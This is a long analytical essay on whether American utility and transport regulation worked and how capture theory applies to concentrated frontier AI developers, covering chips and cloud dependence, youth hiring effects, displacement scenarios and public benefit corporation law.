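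## Studies of whether regulation worked (1962 to the present)

Until 1962, hardly anyone had measured whether American commissions did any good. Economists took almost for granted that electricity and other utility rates would be much higher without them. The University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that nobody had tested this belief. George Stigler, who taught Peltzman at Chicago, and his colleague Claire Friedland then tested it on electricity.

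### An error in a famous result

Stigler and Friedland, in *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, compared electricity prices across the states in the early 1920s, when about a third of them had only recently begun state regulation or still had none. They used regression to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of how urban and how rich each state was, what fuel cost there, and how much of its electricity came from cheap water power. Prices in regulated states differed from prices elsewhere by less than 5%, and the difference could easily have been chance. They found much the same for output. They wrote that the countless orders commissions had issued were "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023)). They suggested that customers and capital could move too easily for a utility to charge much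 above its costs, so a commission had little to correct.

The 5% figure was wrong. Peltzman reported in 1993 that two slips had made the effect look far too small. Such regressions normally code regulated states as 1 and unregulated states as 0, so that the estimate gives the whole difference between them. Stigler and Friedland's data used 10 instead of 1, which made the estimate ten times too small. They also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which would have let them read the estimate directly as an approximate percentage, and this shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. Together the slips divided the effect by about 23, so a true price cut of 25% would have looked like a cut of just over 1%.

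When Peltzman reran the regressions on the original data, the results implied that regulation had lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by over half. But correcting the scale enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so the result was no more statistically significant than before. The 1962 data therefore suggest a large benefit to customers but are too imprecise to rule out no benefit. For three decades, economists had instead cited them as evidence of a small effect. Peltzman thought the mistake had one good consequence, since a result that confirmed the usual view might not have led so many researchers to measure the effects of other kinds of regulation.

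### Which states regulated first

Stigler and Friedland's "unregulated" states also had regulation of a kind, by cities, so the study compared regulation by state officials with regulation by city ones. An electric company needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets, and cities used franchises to bargain over service and rates. Some cities gave franchises to several companies and let them compete. Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions in 1907, and 27 other states had followed by 1914.

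In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), the economist Gregg Jarrell used the timing of the change to test what the commissions were for. He found that the states with the lowest prices had acted first, the opposite of what he would have expected if states wanted to restrain monopolies. Geddes reports in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, that before regulation the early adopters had prices 45% lower than the late ones, profits 30% lower and output per person 25% higher, after allowing for differences in demand and cost. After the change, prices in the early states rose by 25% and profits by 40%. Jarrell concluded that the companies had wanted state commissions to protect them from competition.

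*Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) describes the same result as prices falling more slowly than in other states, so the 25% is best understood as a rise relative to prices in those states. The result could also have a less sinister explanation, because unusually low prices often drift back towards the average, whoever regulates them. A price that starts 45% below another and then gains 25% on it is still about 31% below.

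Corruption in the cities is another possible explanation. Some city officials threatened to let a rival into a company's territory unless the company paid a bribe, and many states let cities cut rates on their own once a contract expired. Because a power station can't be moved, investors might reasonably have stayed away. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states short of generating capacity tended to adopt commissions early, and John Neufeld found in 2008 that states with a lot of capacity to protect did so too. On this view, higher prices were needed to get power stations built.

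Lyon and Wilson saw that the two explanations imply opposite effects on investment. A company that has captured its regulator sells less electricity at a higher price, so it needs fewer generators, whereas a company that trusts its regulator builds more. They followed the states at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937, controlling for the growth of cities and manufacturing, each state's existing capacity and how heavily it was used, and lasting differences between states. Under city franchises, private generating capacity grew by an average of 117% every five years. State regulation cut that growth by about 51 percentage points in their main estimate. They calculated that without state regulation, the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937, and fast-growing California 195% more.

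Less building could have meant less waste, since rival companies in some cities had put up duplicate lines, but that would not explain why Lyon and Wilson also found slower growth in output. Their interpretation is harder to reconcile with the fact that city-owned plants also grew more slowly under state regulation, since those plants had no private owners to enrich. These findings are not conclusive, because they are raw averages and growth was slowing nearly everywhere as the networks filled in. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, reached Jarrell's conclusion in a different way, finding that regulators tended to act when falling prices were hurting the companies.

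### When the formula rewards waste

A commission can also do harm without favouring anyone, simply by applying rate-of-return regulation as written. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what a monopoly does if it wants the highest possible profit and a regulator limits its return on capital. Suppose the regulator allows 8% and the company can raise money at 6%. Once it is earning the full 8%, its gain above the cost of its capital is

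gain = (allowed return − cost of capital) × capital = 2% × capital

The company can no longer increase this gain by cutting costs, because lower costs mean lower permitted prices. It can increase the gain by owning more capital, as long as customers will pay enough to cover the 8%. A hypothetical choice between two power plants with the same output, ignoring depreciation, shows the effect.

| Per year | Plant A ($100m to build) | Plant B ($200m to build) |
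|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $10m | $5m |
| Cost of capital at 6% | $6m | $12m |
| True cost | $16m | $17m |
| What customers pay (running cost plus 8%) | $18m | $21m |
| Owners' gain | $2m | $4m |

A company facing competition would build Plant A because it is cheaper, but the regulated company builds Plant B. Its customers pay $3m a year more, of which $2m goes to the owners and $1m is wasted, even though no official has taken a bribe or misread the rule.

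Averch and Johnson applied their model to telephones and telegraphs and found a second danger. A regulated company may expand into another regulated market and run at a loss there, because the extra capital raises the total profit regulators allow it. If $100m of equipment in the new market raises the allowed profit by $2m a year, the company can lose $1m a year on the service and still come out ahead. By doing so, it may drive out a rival with lower costs.

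The incentive to overinvest depends on the regulator allowing a return above the cost of capital. If the allowed return is 5% and money costs 6%, the owners lose $1m a year on every $100m they invest, and they stop building. Something like this happened in the 1970s, when fuel and interest costs rose faster than commissions would raise rates. By 1981, according to Geddes, utilities were earning 3.91 percentage points less on their shareholders' money than they paid on new debt. Commissions also refused to count some new plants as capital. Managers responded by building small plants or none. Setting a return that avoids both too much and too little investment is difficult, because the cost of capital changes daily and a rate case takes months. Wasteful investment does not make regulation worse than an unrestrained monopoly, since simulations of the same model generally show lower prices and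 higher output with the limit on returns than without it.

### Why an industry might win

By 1972 the economist William Jordan had enough studies to look for a pattern. Regulation seemed to change little in industries that were already monopolies, such as electricity, but it usually raised prices where companies would otherwise have competed, as in transport. Jordan thought regulators protected producers, which would explain both results. Peltzman's later correction weakens the first result, because the best-known evidence that regulation didn't affect electricity prices was the miscalculated 1962 figure.

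In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, was normal. "As a rule," he wrote, an industry acquires regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. He assumed only that politicians want votes and money and that people do not study questions that hardly affect them, so his theory did not depend on officials being corrupt.

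If a rule raises prices so that 50 million customers pay ten companies an extra $100m a year, each customer loses $2 and each company gains $10m. Finding out about the rule, and which candidates support it, takes time worth more than $2, so most customers never hear of it. Those who do would have to organise the others, who would benefit from a repeal whether or not they helped. Each company's $10m can pay for many lawyers and campaign contributions, and ten companies can coordinate easily. A legislator who opposes the rule makes ten determined enemies and gets almost no thanks from customers. The FCC's old practice of hearing only other broadcasters in licence cases added another obstacle, because it excluded even viewers who had organised.

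Stigler's account of what industries ask for is at least as useful as his account of why they get it. He thought most industries would rather have protection from newcomers than cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost Americans about $5bn a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5bn in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery. An industry may also want official minimum prices and limits on rival products. The harm this sort of regulation does to individual advancement is mostly hidden, because it falls on people who never got to start a business.

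Stigler tested the theory on the limits that states put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. Farmers wanted heavy trucks and railroads did not. Limits were looser where farmers had more trucks and where railroads carried goods over long distances, on which trucks could not yet compete. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served a single railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000. Stigler also tested the theory on when states began to license eleven occupations. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing first, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he said the results were not robust.

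Peltzman, who admired the theory, thought it proved too much. If the industry simply won, it should get the price that a perfect cartel would charge, and it rarely did. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the politician's problem into an equation:

majority = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from a policy, f is the chance that a gainer supports the politician, and h is the chance that a loser opposes him. Both chances rise with the amount of money each person stands to gain or lose. The politician raises the transfer until the next dollar would lose him as much support as it wins.

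That point always comes before the cartel's ideal price. Suppose an airline industry's profits would peak at a fare of $100, with five million people flying. Raising the fare from $99 to $100 costs those passengers $5m but adds almost nothing to profits, because other passengers stop flying. A politician would be foolish to allow it. He may also favour some customers over others, which explains rules that do nothing for producers. Chicago Booth Review's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric companies that had to charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one next door to it. Peltzman's version fits the 1970s better than Stigler's, because electricity customers whose bills were rising quickly did organise, and commissions began to side with them.

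### Airlines and trucks without the commissions

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes between states, had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its authority, and in the mid-1970s they charged roughly half as much as the airlines it regulated for flights of the same length. Congress began to remove the Board's powers in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1980.

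Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found "little reason to second-guess" airline deregulation, despite the long transition and their concerns about dominant airlines' market power and the industry's unstable profits. Congress had left safety with a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, and flying kept getting safer. A government can evidently stop protecting companies from competition while still regulating their safety.

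Limits on entry were even harder to justify in trucking, since truckers need no tracks and large firms gain few economies of scale. By Stigler's figures, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while freight grew enormously, and by the 1960s more than 5,000 applications arrived each year. After 1980 the government gave out licences freely, and the number of carriers more than doubled within a decade.

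But union drivers had gained more from the old system than the owners had. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that they had earned 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30% more afterwards. The fall cost union members between $950m and $1.6bn a year, from which she estimated that they had been receiving more than two-thirds of the industry's excess profits. Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, reported that the share of drivers in the regulated part of the industry who belonged to a union fell from about 60% in the 1970s to about 25% by 1990. But *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, which used company records, found that pay at the surviving union companies hardly changed. The losses fell on non-union workers and on the many whose union jobs disappeared.

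Croly might have defended the old arrangement because it gave men with little schooling a well-paid career and he wanted the state to favour unions. Brandeis could have answered that it did so by denying thousands of other men permission to drive for themselves, and the price studies don't show which of them would be right.

Deregulation was also evidence against the theory that had helped to justify it. An industry that controls its regulation should be able to keep it, but most large truckers and airlines tried to and failed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that Congress passed costly environmental and consumer laws in the same years over business opposition. They think Stigler exaggerated when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests that he should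 have proved.

### How to prove capture, and what regulation achieved

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed how easily a study can mistake regulation that serves the public for regulation that serves an industry. He pointed out that long railroad hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set much the same weight limits that Stigler attributed to the railroads' influence. Likewise, if the purpose of licensing doctors was to protect patients from quacks, one would expect it to start in big cities.

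In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, Carpenter and the historian David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Few of the electricity studies meet the last condition, because they infer intention from prices. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the regulation. One repair that contributors to the book examined is an official whose job is to argue for consumers before the regulator, which directly addresses Stigler's problem of the customer with $2 at stake.

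The legal historian William Novak disputes the history behind capture theory. He argues that the reformers who built the commissions knew companies could buy a government, because they had watched railroads buy legislatures. They designed the commissions to prevent this, with expert staff, public records and limits on members' financial interests. Novak also argues that public utility law did far more than regulate rates, because it gave states a way to demand adequate service, on equal terms, from suppliers of water, gas, light and transport. His point is a fair objection to any study that compares a commission with a perfect market, but it does not show that a particular commission worked.

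Private utilities can also be compared with publicly owned ones. Lyon and Wilson found no large differences in how fast private and city-owned electric companies expanded. John Kwoka compared the costs of American utilities in 2005 and found that private companies generated electricity more cheaply, while public ones distributed it to customers more cheaply. His findings come closer to Croly's hope that the public could own the wires and leave the rest to private operators without losing anything than to the belief that public managers are always wasteful, but they don't fully support either view.

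Some of the best evidence that regulation can work comes from workplace safety. California's inspectors chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in 2012 that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the selection was random, neither state politics nor the companies' wishes can explain the difference.

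The apparent effect of regulation was larger in banking, but the evidence that regulation caused it is weaker. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. Congress then introduced federal deposit insurance and required insured banks to submit to examination, and in 1934 nine insured banks failed. The weakest banks had already closed, so insurance does not explain the whole drop, but bank runs remained rare for decades. The same officials could refuse to insure a new bank, and Stigler cited an estimate that they had reduced the entry of new banks by 60%.

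A study would have to measure both failures and entry to detect both effects. Most of this research measured prices. The electricity studies used Census Bureau reports, which covered power companies in states with and without commissions. The research needed many similar places under different rules, such as the 48 states or several hundred workplaces. A national rule for a handful of frontier AI developers would not allow that kind of comparison.

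Individual advancement has been harder still to observe. Counts of new trucking companies, or of the young firms that used Bell's patents after 1956, show that opportunities grew, but not who took them. Hirsch came closer than most to tracking individual advancement because he followed the same drivers from one year to the next. He found that drivers gained far less from holding a union job than the gap between union and non-union pay had suggested. But his records covered each one for only two years, which was too short to show whether a driver who lost a union job ever earned as much again, or whether one who bought his own truck stayed in business.

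## Whether AI developers hold the kind of power Croly feared (2023 to 2026)

By the early 1970s, the studies suggested that regulation did the most harm in industries where companies would otherwise have competed. So before anyone applies a public-interest standard to frontier AI developers, it matters whether their industry is a bottleneck, like Chicago's grain elevators, or a competitive trade, like trucking. It also matters whether the companies' size closes off other people's chances, as Croly believed of the trusts. A standard aimed at companies can change what they charge and whom they serve, but it can do much less about harm the technology would cause however many companies sold it.

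### From chips to chatbots

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they asked ChatGPT for a joke, the application passed the request to OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. A few firms dominate chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud. New applications appear every day, but nearly all depend on the concentrated layers beneath them.

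Companies in the model layer offer access in two ways. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and adapt it. Others keep the weights and let customers' software send requests through a connection called an API. A business that uses an API has no copy of the model, and the developer can change the price or end the service.

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index of general ability and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and the trade site PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

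Staying among the leading AI developers is extremely expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4bn to $17bn in a year, but that it still made an operating loss of $567m. The company had also committed to about $895bn of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

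Much of the developers' spending goes to cloud companies that also invest in or compete with them. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* (Kshirsagar) describes three coalitions: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with DeepMind, which it owns. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the cloud companies are best placed to profit because every developer keeps needing more computing power. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through pricing or access to computing power.

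Nvidia is expanding beyond chips. In September 2026 it announced a $12.93bn deal to buy Hugging Face, the main site from which developers download open models. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie those developers to Nvidia's chips, which run on Nvidia's own software, although Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to rival hardware. Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150m. European merger rules normally cover a purchase only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250m of sales in the EU. Hugging Face falls below that threshold, though a company with low sales can still be a bottleneck.

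### Who can still get in

AI developers undercut one another on price, whereas Chicago's elevator firms agreed on theirs. By November 2026 Meta had released Muse Ember, which scores 36 on the same index and costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. They limit what a leader can charge for work that last year's best model could do, but not for work that only the newest models can do. Customers also still need chips or a cloud company to run an open-weight model.

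Openness can also be temporary. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues that the big technology companies used openness to grow and closed their systems once they were dominant, according to a summary in the trade publication PYMNTS.

Croly's race is not over, because the ranking of the leaders is far from settled. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, put OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60% in January, but Gemini's monthly users rose by more than half in the year to October, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold over about the same period.

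Nearly all the companies competing in frontier AI have enormous financial backing. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more computing power. Meta could enter late because it already had one of the world's most profitable advertising businesses. Its entry helps customers who want a cheaper model, but it is little evidence that a talented engineer without billions of dollars could compete, and that engineer is closer to the person Croly worried about. Frazier, who favours free markets, lists several start-ups in data centres and data supply as signs of new competition, but calls them "faint and flickering".

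The industry is therefore concentrated but does not behave like a cartel. Customers can choose among several good models today. Marciniak warns that the choice may be narrower than it looks, because models with different names can depend on the same cloud company or the same chips.

### If the boom ends

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railroad construction peaked in the early 1870s at $400m a year, nearly 5% of the American economy, according to Fortune (2026). The Panic of 1873 and decades of bankruptcies and mergers followed. By the early 1900s, Kshirsagar writes, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

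Kshirsagar thinks the aftermath of an AI bust could be worse for everyone else. Railroad investors lost money, but the tracks lasted for decades and farmers kept using them. Much the same happened with power stations in the 1930s and fibre-optic cable after 2000. He estimates that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. A newcomer who bought a failed company's two-year-old chips cheaply would have to compete with companies running new ones. He expects that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could afford to keep replacing theirs.

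He also points out that a railroad charged by weight and distance and had little idea which farms were most profitable. A company that sells AI through an API can see which of its customers' products are gaining users and release its own version. Microsoft and Google already sell office software to the same businesses.

The argument about chips is stronger than the rest. Buildings and power connections outlast the chips inside them, and a trained model does not wear out, so a bankrupt developer's model could be valuable to whoever acquired it. Kshirsagar himself suggests that open-weight models could do for the next generation of companies what cheap fibre did for the last. A bust would also hurt the cloud companies, because they are counting on much of the spending that developers have promised. But the cloud companies have other profits to live on and most developers do not, so Wheeler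 is probably right that the cloud companies would be buying and the developers would be for sale.

Frazier's article predates Wheeler's warning, but it contains the usual free-market reply that regulation can also shield established companies from competition. He gives the example of the drug industry, where costly trials and long official reviews keep small competitors out. Vague rules on AI safety could likewise lock in today's methods of training and testing models, even if newer ones would be safer. In line with Stigler's theory, an essay on the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* page adds that legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, and end up with "guardrails that double as moats".

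Frazier's other example undermines his case for competition. He contrasts Western Union, the American telegraph monopoly, with a "more competitive European ecosystem" in which twenty words cost 25 cents in England, while ten words cost 38 cents in the United States. But the British Post Office had taken over the country's telegraphs in 1870 and ran them as a state monopoly. Although the comparison shows that Western Union was expensive, it is not evidence that competition would have lowered its prices.

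Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown in development, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request. Both sides may be right, because an agreement to train new models more slowly could reduce the danger to the public and could also protect the current leaders from competition for a time.

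### The first job

The best evidence on individual advancement so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

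They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Out of every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, 89 jobs remained, when there would have been 110 had those occupations kept pace. The shortfall is

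1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

so nearly half of it consists of growth that never came. By the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. It opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and pay hardly adjusted. It was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the occupations had been diverging since the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates or that AI replaces the kind of work graduates do. The gap is also wider in the ADP records than in national surveys, perhaps because the sample leans towards larger firms and more exposed occupations.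 In support of AI as a cause, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology companies are excluded. A policy brief from Stanford's economic research institute, SIEPR, says other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

Two studies from other countries seem to disagree. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring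 decline* (2026).

The French and American results are easy to reconcile because hiring changes well before headcount does. If an occupation normally replaces a tenth of its staff each year and employers cut hiring by a fifth, headcount falls by only 2% in the first year. A 23-year-old looking for work would notice the cut in hiring, but a researcher studying the whole workforce could easily miss it.

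The Canadian results are harder to interpret. The American method compares exposed occupations with unexposed ones, so it detects an effect of AI only if young people do worse in the exposed ones. Young people in less exposed jobs were doing well in the ADP data, but in Canada they were struggling too, which suggests a common cause such as a weak economy. A slump that hits every young worker could still hide a smaller effect of AI, and larger American firms may have adopted AI sooner. Total employment has not collapsed in any of the three studies, but it remains unclear how much of young people's trouble is due to AI.

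Even a modest loss of first jobs would matter to Croly's idea of a career, in which an organisation promotes people who do good work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses more easily than what they learn from experience. New graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge and need a job to acquire the second. An employer that stops training juniors can hope to hire experienced people from elsewhere, but this won't work if every employer stops training them.

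Concentration probably does not cause this harm. Suppose a junior analyst costs an employer $5,000 a month, and an AI developer can do the same work at a cost of $500. If many developers compete, the price falls towards $500 and the employer saves about $4,500, some of which may reach its own customers. A single developer could charge $4,900 and make $4,400, and the employer would still save $100 by not hiring. The analyst is out of a job in both cases. Competition could even be worse for beginners, because at $500 the AI would also replace people who earn much less than $5,000.

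Who gets the savings depends on how concentrated the AI market is. Bologa quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who say market power in AI causes a "double harm" of lower wages for displaced workers and higher prices for AI. The analyst in the example has to find other work, probably for less, and does not get the cheaper goods that cheap AI might have brought. A rule aimed at the developer would not restore the analyst's job, but it could recover some of the $4,400, which is the reasoning behind several proposals for sharing AI profits.

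### Working on somebody else's terms

Dependence on a few suppliers is closer to what the farmer with one railroad complained about. Marciniak argues that a company's power over its users becomes a kind of private government. He thinks the danger is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how it makes decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions. His test has the advantage of not treating size as wrong in itself, since a large company would pass if it explained its decisions and let customers leave easily.

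A small business that builds a product on one developer's API may meet all four conditions. It needs the model to operate. If the developer suspends its account, it may get no useful explanation and have no one to appeal to. It is hardest to judge whether the business can leave. Several rival models exist, but according to the R Street Institute, business users complain of high switching costs, because they have fitted their software, data and staff training to one supplier.

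The cost of switching suppliers sets a rough limit on how badly a supplier can treat its customers. If a business pays $200,000 a year for AI, and moving to an equally good and equally cheap rival would cost it $50,000 once, the supplier can charge nearly $50,000 extra before the business has reason to leave. If there is no equally good rival, the limit is the cost of doing without AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that cost to rise as companies dismiss staff and reorganise around AI. He adds that a developer could quietly give a disfavoured customer a worse system, and that the customer would struggle to prove it.

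Researchers also depend on these companies. Marciniak points out that universities often cannot afford to reproduce developers' claims about their largest models, and that free cloud credits may steer scientists towards work that suits the donor. This dependence weakens one of the few outside checks on the industry. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) describes a further risk from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An agent that chooses shops or news sources for millions of people would give its maker influence over which ones reach them.

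The same tools also help newcomers. Someone who could never have paid a programmer or a lawyer can now get some of that work done for a small fee, and this may matter more for individual advancement than any of the risks. But the benefit lasts only as long as access stays cheap and open, which depends on how many suppliers there are and what the law requires of them. Of the harms people attribute to AI developers, the loss of this access is the one a public-interest standard is best suited to address.

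### When owners stop needing workers

Carvalho's larger worry is political. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave ordinary people votes, schools and pensions, he argues, largely because they feared revolt and needed workers. AI and robots could remove both motives. He presents this as an essay about an unlikely catastrophe and gives no probability, but the core of it fits into one line. Owners accept a reform if

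cost of the reform < chance of unrest × loss from unrest

Suppose a reform would cost the owners $10bn a year, and refusing it brings a 20% chance of strikes and riots that would cost them $100bn. The expected loss from refusing is $20bn, so they accept the reform. If machines keep the factories running during a strike and cut the cost of unrest to $30bn, the expected loss falls to $6bn and they refuse. Surveillance could also make unrest less likely. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems.

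He doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would rescue people whose work had lost its value, because the owners would have no motive to fund it. He also expects taxes to be harder to collect. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits and its workers' wages. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be few sales or wages to tax.

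Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in 2025, which they called "the intelligence curse", comparing AI to oil. Governments funded by oil often neglect their people because they do not depend on them for taxes. In the same way, a state funded by AI would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. The usual counterexample is Norway, which was already a strong democracy when it found oil and shared the proceeds widely. Its experience suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

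Carvalho's scenario ends with a small human elite in charge. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people in general could lose influence over the economy, the state and other systems they live under, even without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. At each step, somebody would benefit from handing a little more over to machines, and an owner who refused would lose business to one who did not. If this is right, more competition among developers could speed up the process.

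These theories give too much weight to owners' needs in explaining democracy. Retired people could hardly stop production, yet politicians treat them with great care because they vote. Carvalho partly concedes this when he writes that welfare states have become unaffordable but that governments cannot dismantle them. He also observes that elites use elections to settle their own rivalries, so some of them would have reasons to keep elections going. He answers that voting rights last only while the powerful would lose too much by removing them. That may be true, but it predicts how a future elite would behave, and payroll data cannot test it yet.

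A different objection concerns the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while human institutions decay around it. A society in that much trouble might fail to supply the electricity, chips and public order that AI development needs. The rapid progress of the past two years makes continued improvement look more likely than it did in 2025, but it is little evidence of whether institutions would decay alongside it.

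Carvalho makes clear that only part of his argument depends on concentration. He describes an "AI black hole", in which a few developers buy up or squeeze much of the rest of the economy, and this requires them to have a lasting lead over their rivals. Workers could lose their bargaining power even without such a lead, because if anyone could run a human-level system cheaply, whoever already had capital could replace employees with it. In that case, breaking up the leading developers would not restore the employees' bargaining power.

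Concentration would still affect how well a government could respond. As wages shrank, the government would have to tax AI companies more heavily, and Carvalho expects it to give those companies a say in how the money was spent. If it depended on three developers for revenue, rather than three thousand, it could hardly risk offending one and losing the taxes it paid.

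## Public duties that AI developers wrote into their own charters (2015 to 2026)

A government that relied on three developers for its revenue would have to hope that they restrained themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have already set up ways to do this. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Each has also given power over who sits on its board to a separate body that is supposed to put that purpose first. These commitments matter only when investors' wishes conflict with the purpose, and there have been few such conflicts so far.

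### Berle and Dodd

Two American law professors set out the basic disagreement about whom corporate managers should serve in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931 and 1932. By then, the shares of many large companies were scattered among thousands of owners, none of whom held enough to control the managers. Adolf Berle of Columbia argued that managers should therefore hold all their powers in trust for the stockholders. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied that the public was coming to see a corporation as an institution that performs a service as well as making a profit. He argued that managers should be free to consider employees, customers and the public, even if the owners earned less.

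Berle answered that nobody should release managers from their duty to stockholders before offering "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Stockholders can usually tell when a manager who owes them profit has failed them. But a manager who may serve several groups can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group it helped, so none of them can hold him accountable. In 1954 Berle conceded that Dodd had won the argument, at least for the time being, although the enforceable scheme he wanted still did not exist.

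### What a Delaware public benefit corporation must do

In 2013, Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created a legal form close to Dodd's idea. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The law does not set how much weight each should get. Informed directors with no conflict of interest satisfy the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of their decision.

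The people affected cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty under this law. Only stockholders can, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2m worth if that is less. A stockholder who won might still collect nothing from the directors, because Delaware companies may exempt directors from damages for breaches less serious than disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the required interests is neither of these when the directors have no conflict of interest. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, and its board chooses the objectives and measures.

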